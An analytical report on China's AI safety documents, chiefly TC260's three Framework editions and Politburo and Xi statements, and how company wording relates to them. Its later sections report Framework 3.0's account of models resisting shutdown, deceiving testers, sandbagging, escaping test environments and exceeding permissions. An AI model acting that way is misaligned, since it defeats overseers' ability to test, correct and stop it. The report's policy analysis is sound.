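# Chinese state AI safety documents and the safety language of Chinese AI companies

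## The documents, the bodies that issue them and the companies concerned

Since October 2023, the Chinese government and the Communist Party have published several texts about the risks of artificial intelligence. The most detailed is the AI Safety Governance Framework, a technical document that a national standards committee has issued in a new version every September since 2024. Others, such as a few paragraphs on a meeting of Party leaders, a speech by Xi Jinping and an action plan for international cooperation, are much shorter. Chinese AI companies discuss risk in some of the same words. Either side may have copied the other, or both may have read the same foreign paper. To work out which happened, readers need to know who issues these texts, how much force each one has, and why Chinese officials care so much about exact wording.

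### Who speaks for the state

The highest-ranking body is the Politburo, the roughly two dozen people who lead the Communist Party. Xi Jinping speaks for it as general secretary. About every six weeks it holds a study session, where an outside expert lectures, the members discuss the topic, and Xi sets out the Party's line. The session of 25 April 2025 was only the second on AI, after one in October 2018. Outsiders know what was said from a summary by the state news agency Xinhua, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). Xi also speaks about AI abroad and to foreign guests. In July 2026 he appeared for the first time at the World AI Conference (WAIC), a yearly gathering in Shanghai where officials and company leaders speak. Xinhua published his speech as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026).

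The State Council, China's cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, ranks below the Politburo. Its main AI text is the "AI Plus" opinions of August 2025, a plan for spreading AI through the whole economy. The foreign ministry speaks for China abroad. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles, on 18 October 2023, and a ministry spokesperson explained it to journalists the same day in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023).

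The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the country's main internet and AI regulator. It writes binding rules and guides TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, which publishes the Framework. Matt Sheehan and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, call TC260 China's most influential AI standards body in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (2025). In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group solely for AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*, a brief from Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation.

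Two lower-ranking bodies are closer to industry. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) is a research institute under the industry ministry that tests models and writes reports. The AI Industry Alliance of China (AIIA) collects companies' signatures on safety commitments. The two are hard to tell apart in practice. The technology news site IT之家 reported in *《中国人工智能安全承诺框架》发布* (2025) that CAICT runs the alliance's secretariat and that CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, is also the alliance's secretary-general. CAICT also belongs to the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), launched in February 2025 as the counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes the association's leading figures as people with access to power, including the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying and the computer scientist Andrew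 Yao.

In practice, these bodies don't form a single hierarchy. CAICT answers to the industry ministry, while TC260 takes guidance from CAC. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, from mid-2026, adds the planning commission, the science ministry, the police, the security ministry and the army to the list of bodies with a stake in AI, and finds that none of them has a clear mandate to evaluate the risks of the most advanced models. Authority and technical knowledge mostly belong to different people. As a result, texts from the top of the hierarchy tend to offer slogans, while those from lower levels offer categories. TC260 lists dozens of risk scenarios. At the 2025 study session, Xi mentioned no concrete risk scenario and no particular technology, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*.

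### Which texts bind anyone

Most of the texts that deal with AI risk in general have no legal force. The Initiative, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 and all three versions of the Framework are guidance, and the AIIA commitments are voluntary. Politburo summaries are not law either, but Chinese regulators would not ignore them.

The binding rules are narrower. CAC's Interim Measures on generative AI, from July 2023, require providers to "adhere to core socialist values" and to keep out content that incites subversion, according to the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group. In April 2026 CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on human-like AI services, in force since 15 July, which bans virtual partners for minors. Concordia AI's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes its terms. The legislature also added an article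 on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but the article is in a chapter on support and promotion. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* shows that it mainly lists things the government will do, such as funding research and improving risk monitoring.

Sheehan and Singer observe that control over politically sensitive content has been the main force behind China's binding AI rules. Loss of control, meaning an AI system acts outside human direction and people cannot stop or correct it, appears in non-binding guidance. An executive who mentions it is therefore probably not reciting a legal duty, which makes the mention more interesting.

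Guidance can lead to formal standards and binding rules, though. In January 2025, four months after Framework 1.0, TC260 published a draft plan of the technical standards needed to carry it out, and some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect. Ten days after Framework 2.0, TC260 invited organisations to help draft a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to turn such guidance into binding rules much faster than the United States does with its own voluntary framework. According to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*, CAC has held back from new hard law and uses TC260's yearly updates to keep its influence.

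The dates of the first two Frameworks come from SESEC, a European standards office in China, in its annotated *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) and its note *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. The date of the third comes from Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), and the date of the Action Plan comes from Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*.

| Date | Text or event | Who issued it | Binding on companies? | Source |
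|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | Xi, foreign ministry | No | China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
| 9 September 2024 | Framework 1.0 | TC260 | No | SESEC |
| December 2024 | AI safety commitments | AIIA | No, voluntary | IT之家 |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo study session on AI | Xi | No, but sets the Party's line | Xinhua |
| 26 July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | WAIC | No | Concordia AI |
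| 15 September 2025 | Framework 2.0 | TC260 | No | SESEC |
| 28 October 2025 | AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Legislature | Law, but mostly tasks for the state | Concordia AI |
| 10 April 2026 | Regulation on human-like AI services | CAC and four agencies | Yes | Concordia AI |
| 17 July 2026 | Speech at WAIC | Xi | No, but sets the Party's line | Xi |
| 14 September 2026 | Framework 3.0 | TC260 | No | Xinhua |

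### Official formulations

Chinese politics relies unusually heavily on fixed phrases called *tifa*, or official formulations. Howard Wang of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, explains the system in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025). Party leaders debate a phrase in private, agree on the wording, and release it through Party media. Officials then repeat it word for word, because the Party treats the wording as an exact assessment that a paraphrase would change. In 1953 the Central Committee wrote to every Party committee, ministry and newspaper to withdraw the slogan "technology leans to one side" and prescribe a replacement about learning from Soviet science.

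Repeating a leader's phrase is called *biaotai*, which means declaring where one stands. Officials show loyalty by repeating the phrase, and leaving it out may be a form of resistance. In Wang's best example, Xi began in 2014 to press for equal weight on economic development and national security, against an older rule that put development first. Party documents continued to put development first, and the new formulation did not spread until 2020. It has since reached AI policy. The *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), issued by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, calls for "equal emphasis on development and security" near the beginning, and TC260 uses the same phrase in the governance principles of Framework 3.0.

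AI texts show more clearly than most how ideas and wording pass from China's leaders to the bodies below them. According to SESEC, a CAC director told TC260's standards week in November 2023, two weeks after the Initiative came out, to treat it as a guiding framework for writing standards. At a conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for laws and regulations, technological monitoring, early warning and emergency response to prevent abuse and malicious use and keep AI "always under human control". Two months later, the same items, in the same order, made up most of a principle in TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). TC260 also reused almost all of a sentence from Xi's speech about the powers of intelligent technology, and described the new edition as an attempt to answer the four "questions of the times" that Xi had put to the conference.

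Wang warns against the popular practice of interpreting such texts by counting words. When "security" appeared 91 times in the Party's 2022 congress report, up from 54 in 2017, many foreign analysts concluded that security had gained on other priorities. Wang thinks the count proves little, and that a phrase's importance depends on where it comes from, whether it has a place in the main Party documents, and whether other bodies take it up.

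Wang does not write about companies, which are not Party cadres, but they can also benefit from repeating official language. In 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026), the transcript of a state television interview, the law scholar Wen Yuheng calls the Framework a ruler that regulators can hold up against a firm even though it is not compulsory. He adds that following it earns users' trust. Wen was on air to recommend the document, so his claim about users warrants some caution. His point about regulators seems right, because a firm that describes its work in CAC's categories makes an official's job easier. Using those categories takes almost no effort, so it is weak evidence that a firm believes in them. Xi himself has complained of cadres who memorise formulations and do nothing more.

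The most important phrase here is "safe, reliable and controllable", the stated aim of Chinese AI safety policy. Party leaders used the phrase in 2018 and again in 2025. The Chinese word *anquan* covers both safety and security, so translators translate the first term as either "safe" or "secure". English versions can mislead in other places too. For example, the official translation of Framework 3.0 renders the word *yansheng* as "secondary" in one heading and "derivative" in another. Comparisons therefore have to use the Chinese text wherever one exists.

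### The companies

Five of the companies are large and were founded well before the current AI boom. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud group under Eddie Wu, makes the Qwen models. Baidu, Robin Li's search company, makes Ernie. Tencent, which Pony Ma co-founded, owns the messaging app WeChat and trains the Hunyuan models. ByteDance, the parent of TikTok, makes the Doubao chatbot. It recently created a safety department, according to the headlines of Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*. Huawei, Ren Zhengfei's telecoms company, supplies AI chips and models.

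The other four are younger, and AI is their main business. DeepSeek, led by Liang Wenfeng, drew worldwide attention in January 2025 with a cheap and strong reasoning model. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, grew out of Tsinghua University, where its co-founder Tang Jie is a professor, and makes the GLM models. Yang Zhilin's Moonshot makes Kimi. MiniMax, which Yan Junjie founded in Shanghai, and Z.ai are both listed in Hong Kong, so they also have to describe their risks to investors, who want different information than a regulator does.

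### Echo, shape and shared source

There are three possible explanations when a company and a state text use the same language. A company *echoes* the state if it uses wording or categories that appeared first in a state text and that no third source explains better. It *shapes* the state if a state text later takes up the company's own wording, finding or interest. The two have a *shared source* if both drew on a third text, often foreign research or an international agreement.

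Four checks help to choose between possible explanations for matching wording. The first is which text came first, though this is weaker evidence than it seems, because officials debate formulations in private and a company may have seen a draft. The second is how distinctive the wording is, since a long phrase in a fixed order is much stronger evidence than a single common word. The third is the speaker's audience, because an executive appearing beside a vice-minister has reasons to use official language that don't apply when the same person writes a technical paper. The fourth is whether both texts may have drawn on a third source.

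Singer's contribution to the DigiChina forum shows how hard that last check can be. He argues that Xi's description of AI as a "global public good" in April 2025 came directly from the Venice Statement, which an international meeting of AI scientists had issued in 2024. The dates fit, but "public good" is an everyday term in economics and diplomacy, and the published translation of the Xinhua summary has "international public good". Singer may be right about the source, but the wording doesn't prove it. In the same forum, Wagner and Zhou pick out a better phrase to trace, "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response". They found earlier Chinese documents with similar mechanisms, but the wording was new in April 2025.

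In an invented example, the founder of a firm called Lantern Robotics tells customers at a 2026 trade fair that its warehouse robots are "controllable". The Party had used the word by 2018, but that alone doesn't show that the founder took it from the Party, since everything said in 2026 comes after 2018. No official was in the hall. Engineers everywhere call machines controllable, and control theory has a textbook definition of the term. The official texts also use the word in more than one sense. In the Politburo summary, Xi wants AI to be controllable, and he also wants "autonomously controllable" chips and software, which means free of dependence on foreign suppliers.

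Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80 in 100 founders who follow the official texts would call their robots controllable, and so would 60 in 100 who have never read them. Hearing this founder use the word then multiplies the odds that she follows the texts by 80/60, which raises a listener's estimate from 50% to 57%. Now suppose she had instead promised technology monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response, in that order. If 20 in 100 followers of the texts would say so and only 1 in 100 of the others, the odds rise twentyfold and the estimate goes from 50% to 95%. The listener still couldn't tell whether she had read the phrase in a state document or helped to put it there, and the acknowledgements of Framework 2.0 include both Alibaba and Huawei.

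## How the AI Safety Governance Framework sorts risks and where it places loss of control

TC260 organized all three editions of the Framework according to the same plan, which Xinhua gives as "risk classification, technical response, comprehensive governance". Each edition lists risks, then what engineers can do about them, then what governments, companies and industry bodies can do, and finally advice for people who build, run and use AI systems. A company can therefore borrow a class of risk, a single entry or a remedy, any of which is easier to trace than a slogan.

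### Two classes of risk, then three

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (2024) divides risks into two classes, with 13 entries in each. Inherent risks are faults in the technology, such as reasoning that nobody can follow or chatbots that present invented facts as true. Application risks come from how people use the technology, such as when an official pastes work secrets into a chatbot or a criminal uses one to learn how to commit a crime.

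A year later TC260 added a third class, derivative risks, meaning wider effects on society. The 2024 text of 1.0 has only two classes, and both SESEC and the law scholar Wen Yuheng, in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), date the third to 2025, though Geopolitechs describes all three as part of 1.0. Some of the new class was already in 1.0, where the application class ended with a group of "ethical risks" covering discrimination, upheaval in the social order, and AI that people can no longer control. The derivative class includes many of the same risks and adds energy use and harm to education.

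In Framework 3.0, TC260 justifies the three classes by describing AI in three ways. AI is a product of information technology, so it has defects. It is also a tool, so people can misuse it. Finally, it is a science that imitates and extends human intelligence, so it can disturb society, the environment, culture and ethics, and might even escape human control.

The framework's "inherent" class includes at least one risk that is not a flaw in the technology itself. Since 2024 it has included the danger that "certain countries" will use export restrictions to cut off China's supply of chips and software. TC260 seems to classify as "inherent" anything that could stop an AI system from working. Chinese AI companies already know that chips are scarce, so a company's listing chip supply among its risks is weak evidence that it borrowed from the framework.

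### One risk followed through Framework 1.0

Weapons are a useful example because version 1.0 has something relevant to them at every step. TC260 puts them in the application class, under "real-world risks", and warns that AI could greatly reduce the skill a non-expert needs to design, make or obtain nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles.

The framework lists two technical countermeasures for this entry. Developers and providers should limit a service to what the user's situation calls for and remove features that people might abuse. They should also get better at tracing how customers use a system, to prevent its use in manufacturing weapons of mass destruction.

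In a table at the end of the document, which SESEC reproduces, TC260 assigns the same five governance measures to all 13 application risks: graded management of AI systems; traceability; training of specialists; public education and industry self-regulation; and international cooperation. Graded management is the most relevant of these to weapons. Under it, TC260 wants requirements for particular users and uses, and a register of systems whose computing and reasoning capacities pass "a certain threshold", which it doesn't specify.

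The guidelines come last, and version 1.0 has separate ones for developers, service providers, users in key sectors such as government and infrastructure, and the general public. Developers should test their models regularly, for instance in a sandbox (a closed-off copy of the real environment), and write up the results. Providers should reserve a contractual right to cut off customers who misuse a service, and should report safety incidents to the authorities. Organisations in key sectors should assess and grade the risks before they adopt AI. TC260 mostly tells the public to choose reputable providers, guard their personal data and keep children from overuse, and gives them no advice that bears on weapons.

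The closing table stops at governance measures, so readers have to work out for themselves which guidelines go with which risk. Some of its other pairings are odd. TC260 recommends keeping sensitive nuclear, biological and chemical data out of the training set, which is the most direct remedy for weapons misuse, but the table pairs this measure with poisoned data and data leaks instead. For faulty AI systems that disrupt finance, energy or transport, the only technical remedy in the table is tracing end use to prevent weapons manufacture, which looks like a clerical slip. Against hackers who use AI to write malicious code, TC260 proposes protecting the model from tampering, which won't help if the hacker's model is working as designed.

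The 2024 table is therefore more a classification than an engineering plan. Geopolitechs likewise calls 1.0 a "declaration" and 2.0 an "instruction manual", and counts more than 30 measures in the newer guidelines. But 1.0 already had 35 guideline entries. Under one of them, developers should make sure that a commercial product can be rolled back to an earlier version, and Geopolitechs cites this measure as an example of what is in 2.0. The clearer change is that, from 2.0 on, the guidelines follow the life of a system, from research through deployment and operation to use. SESEC expects this arrangement to leave fewer gaps.

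Version 3.0 also divides the work between state and industry more explicitly. Governments write rules and standards and monitor the results, while companies have the main responsibility and must build safety into every step from design to withdrawal. Tang Ning of the China Cybersecurity Industry Alliance told state television that industry bodies could publish case studies, share news of incidents, and bring companies together to write group standards, some of which might become national ones.

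### What Framework 2.0 added

Sheehan and Singer identify three additions in the 2025 edition: risks from open-source models, effects on work and society, and catastrophic risks. TC260 did cover all three in much more depth, but each has some precursor in version 1.0, and a reader who wants to date a company's wording needs to know which parts are new.

Open-source models come closest to being a new subject in version 2.0. Developers release these models with their weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone can download and alter them. In version 1.0, TC260 warned that flaws in a foundation model could spread to products built on it, but it mentioned open source only favorably, as a way to make China's supply chain more secure. In version 2.0, it warned that flaws in an open model could spread to everything built on it, and that criminals would find it easier to train "malicious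 models". Sheehan and Singer call this the first authoritative discussion in China of the risks of open weights, but they are unimpressed by the remedy. TC260 asks only for better assessment of how flaws spread, which doesn't address criminal misuse.

TC260 goes further in the 2026 edition, pointing out that users can strip the safety mechanisms from an open model and that the developer then has no way to update or repair every copy. In the same entry, it criticises closed models because their makers design the safety mechanisms alone, under rules outsiders can't see or easily audit. The presenter of a television interview reprinted by 华侨网 says that 3.0 also lists forbidden acts in downloading and using open models. The subject is delicate for the Chinese government because it has generally supported open-source AI and Chinese developers have released so many open models.

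Version 1.0 covered work in half a sentence, which referred vaguely to AI transforming "traditional views on employment, fertility, and education". In version 2.0, TC260 stated that demand for traditional labour would fall significantly as labour lost value as a factor of production. It also worried that people who rely on AI would lose some of their capacity for independent study, research and creative work, and become emotionally dependent on systems that behave like humans.

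Of the additions in version 2.0, commentators are most likely to overstate the one on weapons misuse. Sheehan and Singer list chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the areas where coverage grew, and they quote a countermeasure in 2.0 that excludes sensitive weapons data from training, but nearly the same sentence is in 1.0. In 2.0, TC260 added an account of how the harm might occur. It warned of "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" relating to these weapons, and suggested that extremists and terrorists might get this knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Sheehan and Singer think this may be the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that modern training inevitably takes in dual-use knowledge, which has both peaceful and military uses.

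Sheehan and Singer also conclude that the main audience for version 2.0 is domestic and includes AI developers. If 2.0 were mainly diplomacy, outsiders could learn little from it about what Chinese regulators will do next. Some evidence does point to a foreign audience, since TC260 publishes an official English translation and presents the Framework as a way to carry out Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative. But version 1.0 led to domestic standards, and CAC released 2.0 at its own Cybersecurity Week, a domestic event, even though the UN General Assembly met the following week. China took a different and vaguer AI initiative to the UN. The third edition also came out at Cybersecurity Week, in Jinan, again with an English half.

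### How the grading works

In Framework 1.0, TC260 called for AI systems to be graded but didn't explain how to assign the grades. Framework 2.0 grades risks by three factors: the application scenario, the level of intelligence and the scale of the application. SESEC lists the five grades as low, moderate, considerable, major and extremely serious. In 3.0, TC260 kept the three factors, set out the grading principles in a three-page appendix and called for stricter measures at higher grades.

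The risk grade applies to a use of AI more than to a model, as two invented cases illustrate. A hotel uses a small model to suggest breakfast menus, and a power company lets a very capable system switch parts of a regional grid on and off. The hotel scores low on every factor because the setting is harmless, the model has little intelligence, and it serves only a few hundred guests. The power company scores high on all three. If the hotel switched to the power company's model, its level of intelligence would go up, but the risk should still get a fairly low grade because the setting would still be harmless and the guests few.

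The scheme is a reasonable way to regulate hospitals and banks. Sheehan and Singer find it rather high-level and bureaucratic so far, and note that TC260 wants each sector's regulators to adapt it to their own field. How regulators weigh an intelligent system in a harmless setting against a simple one in a dangerous setting will matter a great deal in practice.

The scheme is awkward for loss of control because a new model in a company's laboratory has no customers or application scenario yet. Two of the three factors are therefore close to zero, and only the level of intelligence could raise the grade. Yet the incidents in 3.0 include models that broke out of a test environment, which happens before a product is on sale. The register in 1.0, with its threshold for computing and reasoning capacity, was cruder but would be better suited to catching such a model.

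Grading also depends on good tests, and officials admit that China lacks some of them. Wang Zhiwei, a division head at the CAC data and technology centre that helped draft version 3.0, told state television that regular professional testing was urgently needed for contaminated training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of a model's guardrails. Li Yangchun of the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies, which also helped draft it, described a three-layer system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators carry out spot checks.

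### Agents, robots and cyberattacks in Framework 3.0

TC260 explains in the preface that it issued a third edition because AI has moved from "answering questions" to "executing tasks". The systems that execute tasks are agents, which a set of Chinese government opinions (published in translation by Sinocism) defines as systems that can perceive, remember, decide, interact and act on their own. Agents now have a group of four entries at the start of the application class.

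A hypothetical AI travel agent illustrates the four risks, none of which requires the agent to have goals of its own. A thief could steal its login and book flights in the customer's name, which TC260 would call abuse of identity and permissions. The agent might misunderstand a request for "somewhere quiet" and book a remote cabin, a fault in reasoning and planning. A booking site could give it false prices, which is a risk of using outside tools. Someone could also tamper with its memory of the customer, causing errors in every later booking.

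The next group deals with embodied AI, meaning AI in robots, vehicles and other machines that act in the physical world. TC260 covers tricked sensors, injuries in factories and operating theatres, people who become emotionally dependent on a humanlike machine, and failures that spread from one machine to the rest of its group. In Wen's view, this group and the previous one show a structural shift in governance, because regulators used to deal with real-world behaviour that people carried into cyberspace, and agents now carry effects from cyberspace into the real world.

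Version 1.0 had one entry on cyberattacks, about people who use AI to find vulnerabilities, crack passwords and write malicious code. Version 3.0 gives cyberattacks their own group. TC260 warns that attackers can now give orders in plain language, and that defences built on fixed rules may stop working. The group's third entry says that an agent with a legitimate task may break the rules to complete it, form the intention to attack by itself, and carry out the attack. TC260 classes this as an application risk, although it involves no human misuse.

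A second appendix, on managing the risks of agents, takes up about nine of the 48 pages in the Chinese half, more than any other appendix. In late July 2026, seven weeks before version 3.0 came out, China's standards administration approved a project for a mandatory national standard on the basic safety of agent applications, according to an industry weekly from a national engineering centre for industrial control security. If companies start to describe agent risks in TC260's terms, that standard may be one reason.

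### Loss of control in 2024: the last entry on the list

The final risk in version 1.0, after the entries on discrimination and the social order, is "Risks of AI becoming uncontrollable in the future". In a single sentence, TC260 writes that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and end up "attempting to seize control from humans". TC260 gives no evidence, date or explanation of why a machine would do any of this.

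The only technical countermeasure TC260 pairs with the entry doesn't fit the scenario very well either. TC260 says AI in government departments, critical infrastructure and areas affecting public safety should have efficient emergency controls. These may be useful when an automated signalling system fails, but an AI that had copied itself to rented servers in another country wouldn't be in any of those places. Two of the governance measures look more relevant: research into explaining AI decisions, which TC260 wants in order to prevent harm from decisions nobody intended, and a mechanism for reporting incidents and responding to emergencies. But in the table, TC260 assigns both to inherent risks.

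Some of the guidelines in 1.0 deal with human control in a more ordinary sense. Organisations in key sectors should ensure that AI operates under human authorisation, be able to switch quickly to manual methods after an accident, and audit their systems for "safety, reliability, and controllability". This wording is close to the Party's formulation, "safe, reliable and controllable". In the statement of aims, however, TC260 wrote "safe, reliable, equitable, and transparent", and it kept the same four adjectives in 2026. A company that says it is committed to "safe, reliable and controllable" AI has therefore probably taken the phrase from Party leaders or other officials, not from the Framework's own aims.

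The framework uses "loss of control" (*shikong*) in several senses. In version 1.0 the term first appears in an entry about finance, energy and transport, where it means that a system has failed because of improper use or an outside attack. In 2.0 it also covers knowledge about weapons that gets into the wrong hands. In 3.0 it is used for an agent that departs from its instructions and for one robot in a group that malfunctions. An executive who warns of *shikong* may mean any of these, so a listener needs more context to tell which.

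### Loss of control in 2025: a principle and a switch

In the second edition, TC260 added a fifth principle to the four at the front of the Framework, on trustworthy application and preventing loss of control. The original four covered prudence, agile governance, coordination and international openness, and 1.0 had left loss of control to the last entry in its list of risks. Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, writing on CAC's website, called the change a "major leap". According to China Daily (2025), he argued that the main aim had changed from preventing risks to keeping the technology under human control, and that the Framework was now supposed to protect the long-term survival of humanity as well as national security and social stability.

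TC260 also wrote an appendix of principles for trustworthy AI. According to Sheehan and Singer, it lists human control first and says people should keep "the final decision-making authority" at critical stages. To keep control in extreme situations, TC260 suggested "one-click control" and circuit breakers, which halt a system automatically when it crosses a limit. According to Geopolitechs, the framework puts self-aware AI that escapes human control in the derivative class, along with job losses and data centres' electricity costs. Version 3.0 still places escape from human control in that class.

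Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology, wrote in an official explainer that the 2025 edition had brought existential risks into policy considerations, and named weapons of mass destruction and uncontrollable AI as examples. The 2024 edition already included both, so his remark makes more sense as a comment on emphasis. An official skimming the 2024 edition could easily have missed the subject, which the 2025 edition raises in its principles.

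Praise for the latest edition in official explainers is weak evidence, because their writers have every reason to call it a breakthrough. The move of loss of control from the list of risks to the principles is better evidence, because TC260 had to decide on it and has kept it. Sheehan and Singer offer a motive that doesn't require much interest in machine consciousness. An AI system that escapes human control also escapes the Party's control, and the Party would dislike that in any technology.

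### Loss of control in 2026: a fault that models already have

In version 3.0, loss of control comes up in the preface, the principles and all three classes of risk. The most important change is a new entry, "behaviour deviates from expectations", among the model faults in the inherent class. TC260 writes that a model may break rules to complete a task, take system permissions and outside resources without authorisation, and get around safeguards. It may even deceive the people testing it, hide its real abilities or refuse a user's instructions.

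The risk that an AI will acquire outside resources is carried over almost unchanged from version 1.0, published in 2024, but the reason is different. In version 1.0, TC260 described an AI that seeks power, and mentioned self-awareness. In version 3.0, the model is trying to complete its task and isn't sufficiently constrained by rules, so it doesn't need to be conscious or ambitious. This description is much more useful to engineers, who can test whether a model breaks rules under pressure but have no accepted test for self-awareness.

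In a box beside the new entry, TC260 now also cites evidence from industry reports of models that interfered with their own shutdown, models that deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, and models that left a test environment and broke into real systems to improve their scores. A second box, in the section on cyberattacks, again describes advanced models that got past the limits of a test environment and connected to outside networks. The framework therefore classifies the same sort of incident as both an inherent risk and an application risk. A company reporting such an incident in TC260's categories will have to choose one or use both.

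TC260 describes the models' disobedience in the boxes as something that has already happened, whereas 1.0 covered only the future risk of AI that no one can stop. Of AI in general, TC260 writes in the preface that models' ability to learn, optimise and recursively improve themselves has already produced a "self-accelerating trend" (*zijiasu taishi*). Recursive improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better one, which helps to build a better one still. TC260 leaves open whether the speed and direction of this process will go beyond what people can foresee and control, and calls for vigilance. It still treats the full escape from human control, mentioned in the derivative class, as a possibility.

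These incidents also bear on TC260's own remedies. The one-click control in the 2025 edition would fail if a model could block its own shutdown, and some of the models in the box changed or disabled the script that was supposed to shut them down. TC260 acknowledges that such behaviour raises new challenges for controlling and interrupting AI systems and for the validity of safety tests. The last of these may be the most troublesome. In Li's three-layer system, companies, third parties and regulators would all examine the model, but a model that can recognise a test and behave accordingly may mislead all three in the same way.

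The principles also became broader. In 1.0, TC260 promised timely action against threats to national security, the public interest and individual rights. By 3.0, the list also includes risks to human survival and development, and TC260 calls for research towards agreed norms for catastrophic AI risks, a term that doesn't occur in 1.0. The fifth principle lists agents that get out of control as a prominent risk. Much of the rest of its text follows Xi's speech of July 2026, but its heading is a year older than the speech, so TC260 had the theme, at least in this document, before it added Xi's wording.

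### Beside content control and data security

Loss of control was nonetheless a very small part of the Framework at first. The figures below are counts of the entries in version 1.0's closing table that deal with loss of control and with the two subjects Chinese regulators have focused on most. Deciding which entries count as "content" is partly a matter of judgement, since harmful material in training data, for example, could go in either of the first two rows.

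| Subject in Framework 1.0 | Risks, out of 26 | Technical countermeasures, out of 21 | Governance measure of its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data collection, quality and leaks | 5 | 7 | Data security and personal information rules |
| False, harmful or manipulative content | 4 | 4 | Labelling and tracing of AI output |
| AI beyond human control | 1 | 1 | None |

TC260 assigns the one countermeasure in the bottom row to upheaval in the social order as well as to loss of control. Data and content risks, by contrast, have remedies that a company could start immediately, such as filtering a dataset or labelling an image.

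By 2026 the proportions had shifted, but less than the tone of the preface suggests. Of the 17 entries now in the inherent class, seven are about data and only one is about models that disobey. Content control appears in entries on other subjects, where TC260 warns that attackers may trick a model into producing illegal information and that bad training data may have the same result. The first application risk in 1.0 was "information and content safety", but 3.0 lists agents, robots and cyberattacks first, and those entries include autonomous attacks and machines that get out of control.

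The order and number of entries in a list are weak evidence of priorities. TC260 may have put agents first simply because they were new. Sheehan and Singer, writing about 2.0, expected content control to remain central to binding regulation whatever else the Framework came to include, and nothing in the text of 3.0 contradicts them. However, an engineer at a Chinese company who finds a model cheating on its safety tests can now report this under an official heading. Version 1.0 had no such heading, and Sheehan and Singer, SESEC and Geopolitechs do not mention one in 2.0. A company that described deceptive models in its papers before September 2026 probably did not get the idea from the Framework.

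## What the Politburo, Xi Jinping and the Global AI Governance Action Plan say about AI risk

TC260 put loss of control on its list of risks in September 2024, but Xi Jinping's first known public use of the term about AI was in July 2026. Between those dates, China's leaders talked about AI risk mostly in a few fixed phrases, which they repeated and slowly lengthened. These phrases matter because officials are expected to repeat the general secretary's wording, while they can safely ignore a technical appendix.

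### From a slogan to a clause, 2018 to 2024

The oldest phrase is "safe, reliable and controllable". In DigiChina's *Forum* on the April 2025 study session, Wagner and Zhou trace it to the Politburo's first study session on AI, in October 2018. That was four years before ChatGPT, so the leaders who adopted it were very unlikely to be thinking of chatbots that resist being switched off. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German think tank, notes in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* (2026) that "control" in Chinese AI policy may refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology.

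The phrase can still be read in more than one way. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used it in the Party's theory journal *Qiushi* ten days before the 2025 session. Concordia AI, in its newsletter *AI Safety in China*, takes this as a sign of concern about loss of control. But in the same passage Chen complained that advanced countries were maliciously blocking latecomers, so he may have been thinking of foreign suppliers as much as loss of control.

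The Politburo first responded to ChatGPT in April 2023, at a meeting about the economy. It called for an environment that favours innovation and for attention to developing general AI and preventing risks, but did not say which risks. Kristy Loke, a researcher on Chinese AI governance, sums this up in the DigiChina forum as a call to balance AI development with governance.

In July 2023 Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted countries to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that people could press a stop button at critical moments. His remarks appear in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for international limits on advanced AI. Three months after Zhang spoke, Xi announced the Global AI Governance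 Initiative, which also called for AI to stay under human control at all times. TC260 published Framework 1.0 14 months after Zhang's remarks, so Chinese officials were using the idea abroad before TC260 included it in its framework at home.

In July 2024 the Party's Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic policy for years ahead. Its long decision included a promise to "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety". This was more concrete than the 2023 statement because a ministry can build oversight systems, but the clause doesn't specify what the systems should guard against. That October, Xi told a Politburo session on culture that the arrival of generative AI made it necessary to balance development and security. 党建网, a website run by the Party's propaganda department, later reprinted the remark.

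### The study session of April 2025

Xinhua's headline for the April 2025 session was about self-reliance, applications and orderly development. The formal topic, the "development and supervision" of AI, was a little more balanced. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints the Chinese summary beside an English translation, so readers can easily compare how much space each subject got.

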